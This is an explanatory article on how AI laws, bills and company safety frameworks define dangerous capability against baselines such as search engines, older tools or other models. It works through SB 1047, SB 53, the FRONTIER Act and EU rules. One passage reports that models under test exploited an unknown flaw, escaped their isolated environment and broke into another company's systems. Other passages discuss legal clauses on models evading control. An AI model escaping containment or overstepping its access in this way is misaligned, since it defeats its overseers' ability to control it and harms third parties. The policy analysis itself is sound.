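# Marginal-uplift baselines in legal definitions of dangerous AI capability

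## Measuring danger against what people could already do

Some AI laws, bills and company policies count an AI model as dangerous only if it lets people do more harm than they could do with something else, such as a search engine, an older tool or another AI model. For example, should the law call a chatbot dangerous for explaining how a poison works and how chemists make it, if a textbook in the nearest university library gives the same explanation?

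A chatbot may have a different effect from a book that contains the same hazardous facts. A reader has to find the right chapter and understand it, and a book cannot answer a question about a step that went wrong. The chatbot seems dangerous when judged alone, but seems to add no danger if the only test is whether a reader could already learn the same facts. It is more useful to compare what people manage to do with each. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes that safety testers ask less whether a model ever produces dangerous content and more whether it increases the harm its users can do.

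*Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do a harmful task that comes from access to an AI model. The *baseline* is the tools and help the person would have without the model. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds over a stated baseline, while *absolute risk* is the total risk with the model in the world. A *threshold* is the amount of uplift or risk at which a legal duty or prohibition begins.

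Other safety-critical industries often set their thresholds in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation standard, under which failures that prevent a safe landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet put such a figure on an AI model with confidence. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that catastrophes are rare, depend heavily on context and leave little evidence. A comparison can still be informative when the absolute probabilities are uncertain.

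Marginal risk depends on uplift, but also on how many people try, how much damage a successful attempt does and how well others can defend themselves. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), likens an attacker's money, skill and equipment to a ladder to which AI can add rungs. But a model cannot remove some obstacles, such as the need for centrifuges to enrich uranium, even if it can explain the process.

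### Two measures that can disagree

Let *p₀* be the share of people who succeed at a task with the baseline tools, and *p₁* the share who succeed when they also have the model. There are two simple ways to express the uplift:

- the difference, *p₁ − p₀*, in percentage points
- the uplift ratio, *p₁ ÷ p₀*

The difference in success rates equals the baseline rate times (the ratio − 1), so the ratio is of little use for estimating the number of extra successes without the baseline rate.

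| Success with baseline tools | Success with the model | Difference | Uplift ratio | Extra successes per 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.04 points | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2,000 |
| 0% | 1% | 1 point | undefined | 100 |

A law with a fivefold threshold would cover the model in the first row but not the one in the second, while a threshold of ten percentage points would cover only the second. Neither measure suits every harm. Four more successes in 10,000 attempts would hardly matter for petty fraud but would matter enormously if each success started an epidemic.

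Researchers have expressed uplift both as a difference and as a ratio. Koessler and her co-authors use a difference in their sample threshold, under which the likelihood that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio because it has no units and so can be compared across tasks that are scored differently. They give a fivefold effect as an example of the smallest that should worry a safety researcher.

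The ratio is a poor measure when the baseline rate is high or zero. Nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the ratio can never exceed one divided by the baseline rate. If more than a fifth of people succeed with ordinary tools, no model can cross a fivefold threshold. If the baseline rate is zero, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a flag for a new capability and would give it the highest scrutiny. Their example is a novice who obtains from a chatbot a guide to making poliovirus from mail-order DNA. This reasoning works if the true rate is zero, but a trial observes only a sample. If none of 50 people in a control group succeed, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. If 12% succeed with the model, the true ratio could be enormous or only about two.

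Scientific papers can add to the confusion by reporting odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If a fifth of an internet-only group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54% with the model, which is an uplift ratio of 2.7 rather than 4.7. A statute that uses the phrase "five times more likely" should specify whether it refers to odds or success rates.

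### What a comparison clause must settle

A *comparison clause* is wording in a law or treaty that defines a model's danger relative to what is available without it. A workable clause needs answers to five questions, either in its own text or in regulations and guidance.

1. Whose ability does the law judge? A novice, a trained virologist and a state laboratory begin with very different skills and equipment. The same model may give the novice a great deal and the laboratory nothing.
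2. At what task? Writing a laboratory protocol is easier than carrying it out, and a model may help with the writing alone.
3. Against which baseline? The person without the model might have a library, a search engine, last year's chatbots or every AI model now on the market.
4. By how much? The clause can give a ratio, a difference or an adjective such as "significant", which leaves the number to someone else.
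5. Shown to what standard? Somebody has to prove the uplift or its absence, and the outcome may turn on who carries that burden.

A small trial can miss a real difference because it is small. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they want trials large enough to detect the smallest worrying effect at least 95% of the time. Under their approach, a developer who claims a model is safe would have to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance, not just that the trial found no significant difference.

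Actual definitions tend to answer only some of these questions. In its safety framework, Amazon considers whether a model provides "material 'uplift' in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". This wording specifies both an amount and a baseline, but loosely. It gives no number for "material", and "existing tools" might include other companies' models, as Williams and colleagues observe.

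### The marginal-risk framework of 2024

The comparison became prominent in AI policy during a dispute over open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which developers cannot withdraw after release. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, to report on the benefits and risks of such models. The same month, MIT researchers published a study of what a malicious user could learn from an open model about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. They concluded that keeping model weights from spreading appeared necessary to prevent mass harm.

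The study had no internet-only control group. Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a plain-language account by some of the critics, calls it "a cautionary tale". When RAND and OpenAI later ran studies with such a group, neither found that people with a language model were significantly better at finding the relevant information. Those results concern the models of that period, but they show how much a conclusion can depend on the control group.

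A policy brief of December 2023 had already sketched the remedy. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, the brief urged people to consider the marginal risk of open models relative to closed models or to pre-existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into a procedure with six steps, which they adapted from threat modelling in computer security:

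1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk that open models add.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Under this scheme, a model that repeats biological information from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, as in the library-book case. The scheme's attention to defences also matters, because neither the difference nor the ratio accounts for them. A model might help criminals write five times as many convincing phishing emails but do little extra damage if spam filters stop them all.

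Kapoor and colleagues scored seven earlier studies against the six steps, one for each type of misuse, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient as proof of added risk. They also applied the steps to two threats themselves. They found considerable marginal risk for sexual images made without the subject's consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict particular people, and a non-expert could use the adapted models far more easily than Photoshop. They found low marginal risk for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for finding them and defenders could use AI as well.

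The cybersecurity finding is now out of date. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had exploited a previously unknown flaw, escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Because these were a closed developer's models, the incident does not measure what open release adds, but it does show how much has changed since early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues had made their finding conditional on defenders keeping better access to the best tools, and they expected marginal risk to change as models and defences changed. Researchers can publish a new assessment when that happens, but a statute stays the same until it is amended.

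A law also has to fix a baseline and a threshold, but the framework allows several baselines, including hypothetical ones, and sets no threshold. The paper says the framework is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model, because it does not weigh benefits against risks and cannot account for unforeseen dangers.

### Why drafters want a comparison, and why others object

A marginal-uplift baseline appeals to drafters because a rule covering anything able to explain how a poison works would also cover chemistry textbooks, search engines and many harmless AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an association of large AI developers, reserves the companies' strictest procedures for models that are more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". Beyond American companies, the Chinese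 organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI also take this approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which weighs the benefits of openness against its marginal risks at every stage. Outside AI, European transport regulation has a similar principle that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Critics mostly worry that risk will accumulate. Many models can each add too little risk to cross a threshold while the total keeps growing, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, add that companies use inconsistent baselines, which makes this growth harder to notice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes basing release decisions on comparisons with earlier open-weight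 models as "a slippery slope". *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether on the grounds that it excuses unacceptable risk-taking.

A comparison clause also fits misuse by people much better than it fits AI systems that escape human control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a misuse scenario without language models, then the risk that the models add. It notes that loss of control has no such baseline, because without the AI there is nothing to lose control of.

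### Which tools, and as of when

Most of the worry about accumulation depends on the choice of baseline, and two distinctions between baselines are easy to confuse. The first is about which tools the baseline includes. A *pre-AI baseline* leaves out modern AI models, so the comparison is with a person who has books, search engines and perhaps a knowledgeable friend. A *post-AI baseline* includes the AI models already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which of the two they use.

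The other distinction is whether the baseline changes over time. A *frozen baseline* is fixed at what was available on a stated date, while a *moving baseline* is whatever is available when someone judges the model. The two distinctions are independent. A law could use a moving pre-AI baseline by comparing a model with today's search engines and laboratory kits but no AI, or a frozen post-AI baseline by comparing it with every AI model on sale on the day the law took effect.

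A date alone may not make clear whether a baseline includes modern AI. The paper on pre-AI and post-AI baselines gives "2023-level technology" as an example of a world without it. Williams and colleagues describe a 2023 baseline as including the models available that year, when the public could already download Meta's Llama 2. A clause that said only "compared with the tools of 2023" would leave room for dispute over whether Llama 2 was one of those tools.

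Suppose the chatbot in the opening case also tells the user why a particular step failed, which no book does. A rival's open-weight model, free to download since spring, gives the same advice. The chatbot provides uplift against a pre-AI baseline, but it may provide none against a moving post-AI baseline. It does provide uplift against a post-AI baseline frozen at the start of this year, because the rival's model came out a few months later.

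## How AI laws and bills word the comparison

Legislators seldom choose among these baselines openly. They usually set the baseline in a short phrase inside a definition of harm or risk, such as "other than a foundation model", and changing one noun in that phrase can change which models the law treats as dangerous.

A hypothetical case shows how the wordings differ. A company is about to release a closed model (the new model) that can coach a novice through making a biological weapon and work out why a step failed. No book, website or search engine gives that help, but a month earlier another developer released an open-weight model (the open model) that gives it just as well. Does the open model excuse the new one?

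### SB 1047 and the covered model

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most powerful AI models guard against mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI systems acting alone. Its central term was "hazardous capability", according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 20 March text. A covered model had such a capability if people could use it to cause a listed harm that was "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". A model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or if it could be expected to perform about as well as a model trained with that much computation.

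The word "a" in "without access to *a* covered model" makes the baseline a world with no covered models. The open model performs as well as the new one, so it is also covered and is excluded from the baseline. Without either model the weapon is much harder to make, so the new model has a hazardous capability. If the clause had read "without access to *the* covered model", the baseline would have included every rival model, and the new model would not have had a hazardous capability because the open model would still have been available.

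This baseline included weaker AI models that fell below the threshold, so it was not quite a pre-AI baseline. If a small chatbot from 2023 could already do half of the coaching, a developer could subtract that half when measuring its own model's uplift.

According to a footnote in the committee's analysis, the words "in 2024" had stayed in the bill's definition of a covered model by mistake, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. They could have tied the performance test to what a model trained with 10^26 operations could do in 2024. Developers get better performance from the same computing power each year, so a fixed test would have covered more models over time, removing each of them from the baseline.

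The bill set the threshold at "significantly" without giving a number, but it did add a margin. A developer could avoid most duties by making a "positive safety determination", which meant it could reasonably rule out both that the model had a hazardous capability and that it might come close to having one. The developer also had to allow for capabilities that would appear only after outside experts had modified the model.

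The timing made this comparison hard to carry out. The developer had to decide before training began whether it could make the determination, and had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. An uplift trial requires a trained model, so the developer would have had to rely on forecasts from smaller or older models. A developer that could not make the determination in advance had to put safeguards in place, train the model and then test it.

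Amendments that spring renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". It included a short cut for a model that would score lower than an existing reference model on every relevant benchmark and had no greater general capability. The reference model had to be one already thought safe, either because it held the exemption or because it was smaller and plainly lacked hazardous capabilities. The company in the test case could use the open model as its reference only if the open model held an exemption, and even then an equal score would not qualify.

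### From difficulty to information

By late August 2024, when both houses had passed the bill, the comparison had moved from the list of "critical harms" to an exclusion. The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), excludes any harm that stems from a covered model's output if the same information is "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than covered models and their derivatives.

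The March wording compared how difficult a harm was to cause, while the final wording compared what information people could get. A chatbot that draws only on published facts but cuts six months of reading to an afternoon would make the harm significantly easier to cause, so it could have a hazardous capability under the March text. Under the final text, the developer could reply that every fact was already public. The virology study described earlier, in which both groups had the internet and the group with a frontier model did much better, would be direct evidence of danger under the March text, but under the final text a developer could accept the result and still argue that the model had supplied no new information.

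The phrase "ordinary person" limits that argument. A method published in a specialist journal might still not be reasonably accessible to someone who has no training and does not know what to search for. The harm would then count, even though a virologist could easily have found the article. The bill does not specify whether the ordinary person must be able to understand the information or only to obtain it. "Accessible" suggests that obtaining it is enough, which would let a developer rely on a paper that few readers could follow.

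The final text also changed the baseline by redefining a covered model. It dropped the alternative test based on performance and required a model to use more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train. Suppose the open model matches the new model but cost $60 million to train. It is not covered, so it counts as an outside source, and the information it gives can excuse the new model. If it used more than 10^26 operations and cost $150 million, it is covered, and the same information cannot excuse the new model.

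Very large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so few people can run one at home. But if a website offers the model for free, an ordinary person can access it as easily as a search engine.

From January 2027 a state agency could have set a different computing threshold by regulation. Raising it would have freed some developers from the bill's duties, but it would also have added their models to the baseline for everyone else. The bill's list of derivatives includes a copy of a covered model fine-tuned (trained further on new data) at a cost of more than $10 million but, read literally, omits one fine-tuned for less. A cheap modification of a covered open-weight model might therefore have counted as an independent source, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

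Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected more to how the bill defined covered models than to the comparison, because he thought a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. But he also said that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before it protects the public (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

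### SB 53 and the foundation model

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the bill as part of a shift towards transparency and away from disputed parts of SB 1047, such as developer liability. Large developers must report serious incidents and publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which risks they must write about.

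The definition excludes risk from information that a frontier model outputs if the public can already get that information in a "substantially similar form" from a source "other than a foundation model". In this family of laws, a foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The term has no minimum for computing power or cost.

That makes the argument about training costs irrelevant. The open model is a foundation model whether it cost $60 million or $150 million to train, so it is excluded from the baseline for the new model. The small 2023 chatbot is also excluded, although SB 1047 would have kept it in. The result is close to a moving pre-AI baseline.

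SB 53 also drops the vetoed bill's reference to an ordinary person. Information is public if it is accessible to anyone, so an obscure conference paper that only a specialist would think to look for can trigger the exclusion. On this point, SB 53 covers less than the vetoed bill would have.

The words "substantially similar form", however, suggest that a model can add something even when every fact it uses is public. If thirty papers each give one step of a procedure and none gives the order, a model that assembles the steps into a working protocol gives its user something that no public source offers in a similar form. Coaching is harder to classify. A textbook may list four reasons why a culture turns cloudy, while the model looks at a user's photograph and picks the right one. The developer would call that the same information, and a regulator would reply that a diagnosis differs from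 a list. The regulator seems to have the better argument, since otherwise the word "form" would add nothing, but the statute gives no test for how similar the form must be.

The weapons clause in SB 53 covers "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is an absolute standard, because help as good as an expert's qualifies even if other models already provide it. In the test case, the new model meets this standard, and the exclusion does not apply because the only other source is a foundation model.

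AI-written text can still enter the baseline. "Source" naturally refers to the place where a person finds the information, and a web page is not a foundation model even if a foundation model wrote every word on it. If a user of the open model posts its instructions on a public website, the new model's developer could cite that website as part of the baseline. A court might treat the page as a mere copy of AI output, but the clause does not require it to. Search engines raise a similar problem because many now put an AI-written answer above their links, and the clause could apply differently to the answer and the links.

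Specialised AI tools may also stay in the baseline. A program trained only on protein sequences, which can design proteins but cannot hold a conversation, arguably lacks the broad training data and general output that the definition requires. If such a program is free online and provides the same design as the new model, the developer could cite it as part of the baseline.

### New York and the first federal draft

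New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Carnegie Endowment noted that this version would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. Later amendments brought the act's definitions close to California's, including the exclusion for information available from sources other than a foundation model.

The wording then reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have blocked state regulation of AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Under such a ban, a federal definition that differed from California's baseline could have become the rule for the whole country.

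The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely followed the state laws. One exception was that the draft did not require the deaths or damage to arise from a "single incident". This matters for uplift because a model that helps a thousand criminals each do slightly more damage may never contribute to one disaster large enough to count, even though its total effect could be enormous. The bill that followed in July restored the single-incident requirement.

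### Two baselines in the FRONTIER Act

The July bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

- help with the development or release of a weapon
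- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The bill's weapons clause refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" instead of SB 53's "expert-level assistance", which makes the standard comparative rather than absolute. The bill also adds cyber weapons to SB 53's list of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It repeats SB 53's exclusion nearly word for word, including the phrase about sources other than a foundation model.

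The definition therefore contains two baselines. The weapons clause uses anything available to the public as its baseline, with no exception for AI models. The exclusion uses anything accessible to the public except foundation models. A weapons risk must satisfy the weapons clause before the exclusion matters, and the exclusion can only remove risks from the definition.

| Where else the public can get the same help | Does it meet the weapons clause? | Does the exclusion apply? | Is it a catastrophic risk? |
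|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A free online manual | No | Yes | No |
| An open-weight model only | No, read literally | No | No, read literally |
| A textbook has the facts, but nobody offers the coaching | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |

The test case is in the third row. The exclusion does not protect the new model, because the open model is a foundation model. But on a literal reading, the weapons clause never applied to the new model, because its help is already publicly available from the open model.

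A government lawyer would have a good answer, because courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. If public AI models count in the weapons clause, the words "other than a foundation model" would have almost no effect, since the clauses on unsupervised crime and loss of control concern what a model does, not what it tells people. "Publicly available" should therefore mean available from something other than a foundation model in both places.

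The developer's lawyer could cite *Russello v. United States* (1983), in which the Supreme Court presumed that Congress acts deliberately when it includes words in one part of a statute and omits them from another. The FRONTIER Act excludes foundation models from a baseline a few lines later, so its drafters plainly knew how to do so. The government's reading seems better to the extent that it gives both provisions a purpose, but it would require a court to add words to a clause that makes sense without them.

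Under the literal reading, no public model could ever meet the clause, because a model's own help becomes publicly available once the company puts the model on a public website. A court could avoid this absurd result by counting only help that the public can get without using the model being judged. Even then, the new model would fall outside the clause, because the open model gives the same help. The drafters could end the dispute by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause.

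The change from "information" to "assistance" also matters, because a person can have all the facts and still need help. "Assistance" therefore covers the part of uplift that an exclusion for public information tends to miss. A new model's coaching is clearly assistance that the public cannot get from a library, but it may be little different from what other capable chatbots already offer. The clause is thus stricter than SB 53's exclusion when the comparison is with books and, read literally, much looser when the comparison is with other AI models.

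The exclusion could still remove some of what "assistance" covers. In the last row of the table, the coaching meets the weapons clause because nobody else offers it, but the developer would then argue that the risk comes from information in the textbook. Whether that argument succeeds again depends on "substantially similar form", and on whether a tribunal judges the conversation as a whole or fact by fact. Judging it fact by fact would favour the developer, because even an expert's advice consists largely of published information.

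For cyber weapons, the baseline already includes software flaws and exploit code published by security researchers, and free toolkits that automate much of an attack. A developer could argue that its model only helps with what those tools already do. That argument fails when the model carries out the attack without human oversight, because the clause on unsupervised conduct contains no comparison. A model that falls outside the definition when it helps a person write malicious code could therefore meet the definition if it used the same code on its own.

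The definition affects provisions throughout the FRONTIER Act. Large developers must set thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Independent organisations also assess whether the largest developers have reduced their models' risks to an acceptable level. The bill treats that level as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A danger that the definition leaves out doesn't count toward that risk, so on the literal reading, an assessor could weigh the new model's benefits to medicine against a weapons risk of zero.

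### Lowering the barrier to entry

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. One of its examples was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

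The European Union still uses similar language. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The code's description of weapons risks includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the damage they could cause.

The American order and the European Code differ on whose ability matters. The order's example is about non-experts, so it does not fit a model that makes a trained virologist far more dangerous without helping a beginner, though such a model might still pose a serious risk under the order's broader definition. The Code covers malicious actors of any skill, and its wording on greater damage applies naturally to experts, who have already passed the barrier.

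"Lowering" implies a change from some baseline, but neither text specifies one. If the baseline is the world as it stands, the open model has already lowered the barrier and the new model lowers it no further. If the baseline is the knowledge and skill a person needs to make a weapon without AI, the new model lowers the barrier for each of its users, even if they could have downloaded the open model instead.

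The executive order fits a baseline without AI slightly better, because its main test was high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk, and the lower barrier was only an example. A model can perform well at such tasks even if another model already does. The Code is more open to argument. It calls for developers to assess the risk from their own model, and a developer could argue that the risk from a second copy of an existing capability is small.

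The EU AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the open model is among the most advanced, the new model's matching it is a reason to regulate the new model. An American developer reading the FRONTIER Act literally could use the same match as a defence.

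The Code also has a provision similar to SB 1047's limited duty exemption. Developers may do less assessment work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with acceptable risks. Because the comparison is again with a safe model, the provision does not help a company whose best argument is that somebody else has already released something equally dangerous.

### The clauses side by side

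| Text | Status | Operative words | What the baseline leaves out | Does the open model excuse the new one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | Superseded | "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Models above the computing line, or about as capable | No |
| SB 1047, final text | Vetoed, 2024 | Information accessible to "an ordinary person" elsewhere | Covered models and their derivatives | Only if it is not covered and an ordinary person can reach it |
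| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Enacted | Information in "substantially similar form" elsewhere | All foundation models | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, weapons clause | Bill | "assistance that is not publicly available" | Nothing is named | Yes, read literally |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, exclusion | Bill | Nearly the same as SB 53 | All foundation models | No |
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked, 2025 | "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Not stated | Unclear |
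| EU Code of Practice | In use | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" | Not stated | Unclear |

None of these phrases contains a date, so none fixes its baseline at a point in time. Where AI models count as alternatives, the order of release matters. The open model came out when nothing similar was public, so the help it gave met the FRONTIER Act's weapons clause. The company that followed a month later could cite the open model as an existing alternative, although a terrorist would get the same help from both.

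### The bills before Congress in December 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would give the government stronger powers, letting it block models found to be dangerous, and none would displace stronger state laws. SB 53's treatment of foundation models could therefore stay in force alongside a federal definition with a weaker baseline, and a developer might have to describe a risk under California law that did not count as one under federal law.

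The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Developers would make many of the first judgements about danger, so an ambiguous baseline would give them considerable freedom in those judgements. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Under a licensing system, the company in the test case could argue that refusing its application would protect nobody, since the open model is already on people's computers. Whether officials may accept that argument depends on the baseline.

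The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe its emergency power in absolute terms. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said the government could stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The ordinary meaning of that phrase would cover the new model even if the open model posed the same danger. But a press statement is not a statutory definition, and a lawyer could still argue about what "pose" means when the danger exists anyway.

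The draft would also require models to meet safety standards set by the government. Officials could then set the baseline in those standards instead of the statute, and they can revise standards more quickly than Congress can amend a law. They could compare a model with the internet, with other AI models or with nothing.

One power in the draft avoids the problem. Hashim and colleagues say the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within the Commerce Department, could make companies keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Officials would apply such a limit by measuring how fast a company's own models improve, regardless of what the public could download from somebody else.

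## The possible baselines and what each would catch

A limit on how fast a company's models improve also uses a baseline, the company's own earlier models. A law could use several others, and companies have often left their choice vague. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), noted that published safety frameworks typically share one biological threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological threat, "compared to other available resources". Those resources could include a library, a search engine, a rival's chatbot or a virologist the person knows.

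An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Researchers give groups of novices different kinds of help with a harmless laboratory task that stands in for making a biological weapon. In the group using a company's new model, 17% succeed. One version of the law flags a model that raises the success rate by at least ten percentage points, and another flags a model that at least doubles it.

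| Baseline | Success with the baseline | New model's lead | Uplift ratio | Does either law flag the new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | 16 points | 17 | Both do |
| Tools of 2021 | 5% | 12 points | 3.4 | Both do |
| Today's search, without AI | 6% | 11 points | 2.8 | Both do |
| The developer's own last model | 9% | 8 points | 1.9 | Neither does |
| Best open-weight model | 14% | 3 points | 1.2 | Neither does |
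| A competitor's model | 15% | 2 points | 1.1 | Neither does |
| A human expert as tutor | 30% | −13 points | 0.6 | Neither does |

Moving from the tools of 2021 to today's search engines changes the baseline by one point. Adding the best open-weight model changes it by another eight points, so the decision to count AI models matters far more here than the baseline's date.

### No tools

No major developer's policy uses a person with no resources as the baseline, but a study without a control group comes close to doing so. The MIT study of open models and pandemic pathogens had no control group, so it could not separate what the model contributed from what its users could have found online.

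This baseline is stable, since a person without books or the internet will know about as much next year as this year. Regulators could therefore use it to compare models released years apart. But it catches far too much. In the example, the tools of 2021 raise the success rate from 1% to 5%, so an old search engine would count as dangerous under the doubling law. The baseline also describes very few real attackers, since almost anyone planning an attack has a phone.

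### Tools of a fixed past date

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, has the best-known frozen baseline. A model reaches the "High" level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI repeated this wording in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains to regulators how the company means to comply with California's SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI still describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach.

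OpenAI's cutoff date falls before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so it excludes nearly all the chatbots that people now use. It also prevents a rival's release from excusing a new model, because the model's lead in the example stays at 12 points however many similar models come out. OpenAI's test is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, since it excludes a website that went up last week, which SB 53 lets a developer count.

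The word "unlimited" favours the developer, because a control group with unlimited access could read every paywalled journal and use expensive specialist software, which few novices can do. If that raised the baseline from 5% to 8%, the new model's lead would fall to nine points and the ten-point law would no longer cover it.

The 2021 date is also hard to apply. OpenAI was already selling access to its language model GPT-3 that year, and DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in July. A lawyer could argue that both were "tools available in 2021". Researchers also can't easily recreate the internet of 2021 for a control group. They can block chatbots, but the remaining websites will include material added since then, so a trial would probably use today's search as a substitute.

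OpenAI uses other baselines for other dangers. For AI that speeds up AI research, a model reaches the High level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would, "relative to those researchers' 2024 baseline". Researchers in 2024 already had chatbots that could write code, so this is a frozen post-AI baseline. A frozen baseline suits this danger because a company that compared each month with the last might see only small accelerations while its research became many times faster.

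The High level for cybersecurity has no baseline date. It covers a model that removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". If a rival's model has already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that the bottleneck no longer exists, so its own model cannot remove it.

### Today's internet search

Amazon compares its models with public research and existing tools, "such as internet search". This baseline is close to what an ordinary person has, and it is easy to test because the control group needs only a web browser. With this baseline, both laws flag the new model in the example, though the ten-point law does so only narrowly. If search produced a success rate of 8% instead of 6%, only the doubling law would flag the model.

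Amazon's threshold has other conditions that can matter more than the baseline. The model must offer "expert-level, interactive instruction" and must enable a non-expert to "reliably" produce and deploy a weapon. A 17% success rate is hardly reliable. Amazon could therefore accept that the new model nearly triples the success rate and still conclude that the model falls below the threshold, even though a one-in-six chance of a working weapon is very dangerous.

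The AI-written answers in search results complicate SB 53's exclusion and also make "internet search" an ambiguous baseline. OpenAI's newer framework, for example, uses two baselines for biological and chemical weapons. Its lowest tier covers models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", while the next tier uses the tools of 2021. If search engines' AI answers help novices as much as the best open-weight model does, the new model could fit both tiers, because it would lead search by only three points, which might count as minimal, but lead the tools of 2021 by 12 points.

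Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* avoids this ambiguity by explicitly excluding general-purpose AI from the baseline. A catastrophic outcome falls within the framework only if it is "net new", meaning that people cannot currently bring it about with existing tools "but without access to general-purpose AI". This is a moving pre-AI baseline, much like the one in SB 53. Meta uses it to decide which kinds of harm to plan for, before testing any particular model.

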